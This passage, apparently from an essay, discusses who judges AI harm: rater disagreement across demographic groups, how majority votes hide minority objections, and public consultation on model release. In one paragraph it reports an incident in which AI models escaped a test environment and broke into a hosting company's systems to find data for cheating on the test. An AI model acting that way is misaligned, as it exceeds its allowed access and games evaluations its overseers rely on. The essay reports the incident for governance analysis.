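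The two dangers differ most on the last question. Executives who release a dangerous model can catch the disease it helps to create, and they face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but they will probably never apply for income support. Hansson's later version of the method, *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), has a separate step for finding troubling combinations of roles. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies it to a way of processing cryptocurrency transactions, singles out people who decide and benefit without comparable exposure, because they have a reason to take chances. By that standard, outsiders are needed more urgently for the unequal harm than for the universal one.

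In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to the risks of AI. They rated users and other affected people as the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data as the least. They considered these companies more vulnerable to some risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and environmental harm.

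Moving a decision from a company to a government doesn't by itself answer the fourth question. Soon after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive over a possible way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access. Domino and Weedon complain that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence. The government later lifted the restrictions, but the people at risk from a cyberattack had no obvious say in either decision.

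The model doesn't provide a formula for combining the seven answers, and what counts as fair depends on the assessor's moral theory. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat the model as a way to supplement probability calculations, not replace them.

### Whether different judges give different answers

People see risks differently. In an American survey published in 1994, James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz found that white men tended to rate environmental and health hazards as less risky than white women and people of other races did. Most of the gap came from about 30% of the white men, who rated the risks very low. Attitudes to AI vary too. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 63% of male AI experts expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of female experts. In another Pew survey that year, about half of adults in the United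 States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea.

General attitudes don't show how people would judge a particular output, so researchers give the same material to many raters. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The majority disagreed with a safety expert employed by the developer on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Replacing this expert with a popular vote would have made the standard much looser.

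Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity to judge a set of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. When a woman and a man rate how harmful they personally find the same image, the woman has a 55% chance of giving the higher score, where 50% would mean no difference. A Black rater has a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a White rater. The difference between the youngest and oldest raters was statistically significant but tiny (50.3%). All these differences shrank when raters judged how harmful other people would find the image.

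The differences were clearer in narrower groups. Black raters overall agreed with one another 1.12 times as much as with everyone else, but for those aged 18 to 27 the figure was 1.39. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) similarly found no clear effect of race or gender alone on ratings of chatbots, but Asian women reported fewer safety problems than Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. A panel could therefore meet its targets for women and for Asian people without including any Asian women.

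A more recent study suggests that demographic categories may explain little about how people judge harm. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. The topic of the request explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. The raters' traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. People who had experienced online abuse tended to give higher ratings, but race, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own. Li and colleagues add that the design limits how much traits could explain, because most of the variation was between requests.

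Li et al. and Rastogi et al. both chose many borderline cases, so judges would probably disagree less on ordinary material. The choice of judges matters most where a rule is hardest to write. But a person's race or gender is a poor predictor of their verdict.

### What a majority vote hides

Small average differences can conceal a large one on particular outputs. Suppose 100 people, ten of them from a minority, rate two replies from a chatbot:

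| Raters who call the reply unsafe | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minority | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Everyone else | 27 of 90 | 20 of 90 |
| Total | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Majority verdict | Safe | Safe |

Reply 2 might contain an insult that most outsiders don't recognize. If the chatbot produced 50 replies like it, the minority raters would object to every one and be outvoted each time. Hiring ten times as many raters in the same proportions wouldn't change the results. For this reason, Yu and colleagues warn that a majority vote can mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it.

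A developer could instead flag any reply that a majority of some group calls unsafe. That rule catches Reply 2, but it produces many false alarms. If every rater in every group has a 30% chance of objecting to a reply, six or more people in a group of ten will object about 5% of the time. With 30 such groups, at least one would flag the reply by chance about 77% of the time.

It is more reliable to look for a group that repeatedly objects to the same kind of reply. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) does this by modelling the rules that different groups of raters seem to follow. Rules specific to one group tended to apply to the examples on which that group disagreed with others. The study doesn't claim that people's identity causes them to follow these rules, but a developer could use the results to decide which policies to review.

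### Bringing in other people

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University criticizes governments for mostly leaving AI risk management to the companies that build or use the systems. It cites the regulation scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that firms lack independence, are weak on questions of public values and represent hardly anyone beyond those with an economic stake in them. Other scholars think there is no realistic alternative, because companies have most of the expertise and money. The essay accepts that regulators need expertise and money but denies that these are enough.

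The essay also proposes starting with the harm, mapping everything that contributes to it, and only then choosing where to intervene. Companies usually start with something a model can do and ask what harm might follow. After Hurricane Katrina, for instance, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but the broken levee was only one reason nearly 1,400 people died. Depleted public services were another. A similar map of the benefits case would include the model's training data, but also the number of staff who hear appeals, which may be much cheaper to change. People who have been through an appeal would know things about it that the model's developer does not.

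Domino and Weedon want human rights at the centre, and object that even words such as "mitigation" and "safeguard" favour technological solutions. One of their examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find data that would help them cheat on the test. News reports described a "rogue" agent. Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope, although they described several human decisions that had contributed to the incident.

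A rights approach can also produce measurements. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, by Raman, Chabot and Popken, draws on the UN's principles for business to develop a computational method for assessing a model's risk to human rights. For a small minority, a list of rights has an advantage over a seat on a panel, because members of the minority can appeal to the list without winning a vote.

The clearest example of new authors keeping the old definition of risk comes from India. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, as many engineers do. Its database of risks in education and lending is designed around Indian conditions and covers caste bias, which the paper says Western lists leave out. Many Indians use initials to hide their caste, which complicates both privacy and the detection of bias. *ASTRA* also counts missed benefits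 as a risk, such as when a farming tool helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections.

Their list is narrower than some critics would like. It includes a risk only if a new version of the AI system could conceivably reduce it, so it excludes job losses and other broad social effects. Local authors also have to decide which risks count as safety risks.

### Who speaks for a group

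Even when academics in India compile a database, we still don't know what a smallholder would have put in it. Anyone who invites "the community" to take part has to choose particular people, and those people may disagree.

In *DisaBench* (2026), four raters judged harms that language models might do to disabled people. They ranked the kinds of harm in nearly the same order, but one rater's typical score was 2 and another's was 4. Each gave the highest scores to harms close to their own disability. When they judged whether a model's replies were harmful, they disagreed on 27% of them. A few representatives may therefore be enough to decide which kinds of harm belong on a list, but a severity threshold would depend heavily on which rater the developer asked.

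Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, suggests collecting people's own experiences with AI and turning them into evaluations that could influence decisions. This avoids choosing representatives in advance. But people can contribute only if they know they have something to report. An applicant who doesn't know that an AI system read the application, for example, will blame the caseworker.

### Dangers that few people understand

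A panel of benefit claimants can't work out whether a model would help someone make a virus more contagious. A developer also can't safely show them all the evidence, because the details might help an attacker.

The panel could still help choose the limit in Rudner's problem. Specialists would estimate the probability that the model is dangerous, and the panel would say how much worse a wrong release is than a needless delay. This is hard, since people's answers to such questions can change with the wording. But the same is true of executives, who also have a financial interest in a short delay.

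Participation might not change priorities the way critics expect. Li and colleagues found that requests linked to crime, self-harm or harm to children got higher ratings, while those linked to psychological and social harm got lower ones. A randomly chosen panel could easily keep weapons at the top of the list and put demeaning summaries of minority applicants at the bottom. Someone who thinks those summaries are a serious wrong would then need an argument that doesn't rest on majority opinion.

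### Whether consultation changes anything

According to the Knight essay, US guidance requires federal agencies to engage affected people when they design AI systems but doesn't say how. An agency could hold one meeting and then carry on as planned.

*Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment* argues that people's willingness to accept a risk depends partly on whether they trust those who manage it and regard the procedure as legitimate. If so, a company has a motive to consult people about a danger without reducing it, because consultation alone could make the danger more acceptable to them.

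Consultation has sometimes made a difference. In Chester, it changed what the environmental study measured. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test of stereotypes, and in 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability from this exercise to those it used for its Claude models. This change was modest, and nobody asked the participants how much harm should be enough to stop a model's release.

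A panel's powers matter more than how often it meets. A right to a written answer takes a developer little work to honor and leaves a record that journalists and regulators can use. A right to add harms to what the developer must test for is stronger. A veto over releases would be the strongest, but it would let a handful of possibly unelected people withhold a useful system from millions.

A developer could grant any of these powers without changing its definition of risk. OpenAI, for example, could keep judging risks by likelihood and severity while outsiders proposed harms, rated outputs group by group and helped set the limit for acceptable error. In the benefits case, a panel could add wrongful refusals to the list without any further effect, because $400 million in losses is far below the severity threshold. To stop the system, the panel would also need the power to change the specification,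 for instance by adding a 5% cap on individual risk. A regulator could impose the same cap without consulting the applicants, which would make them safer but give them no say in the decision.
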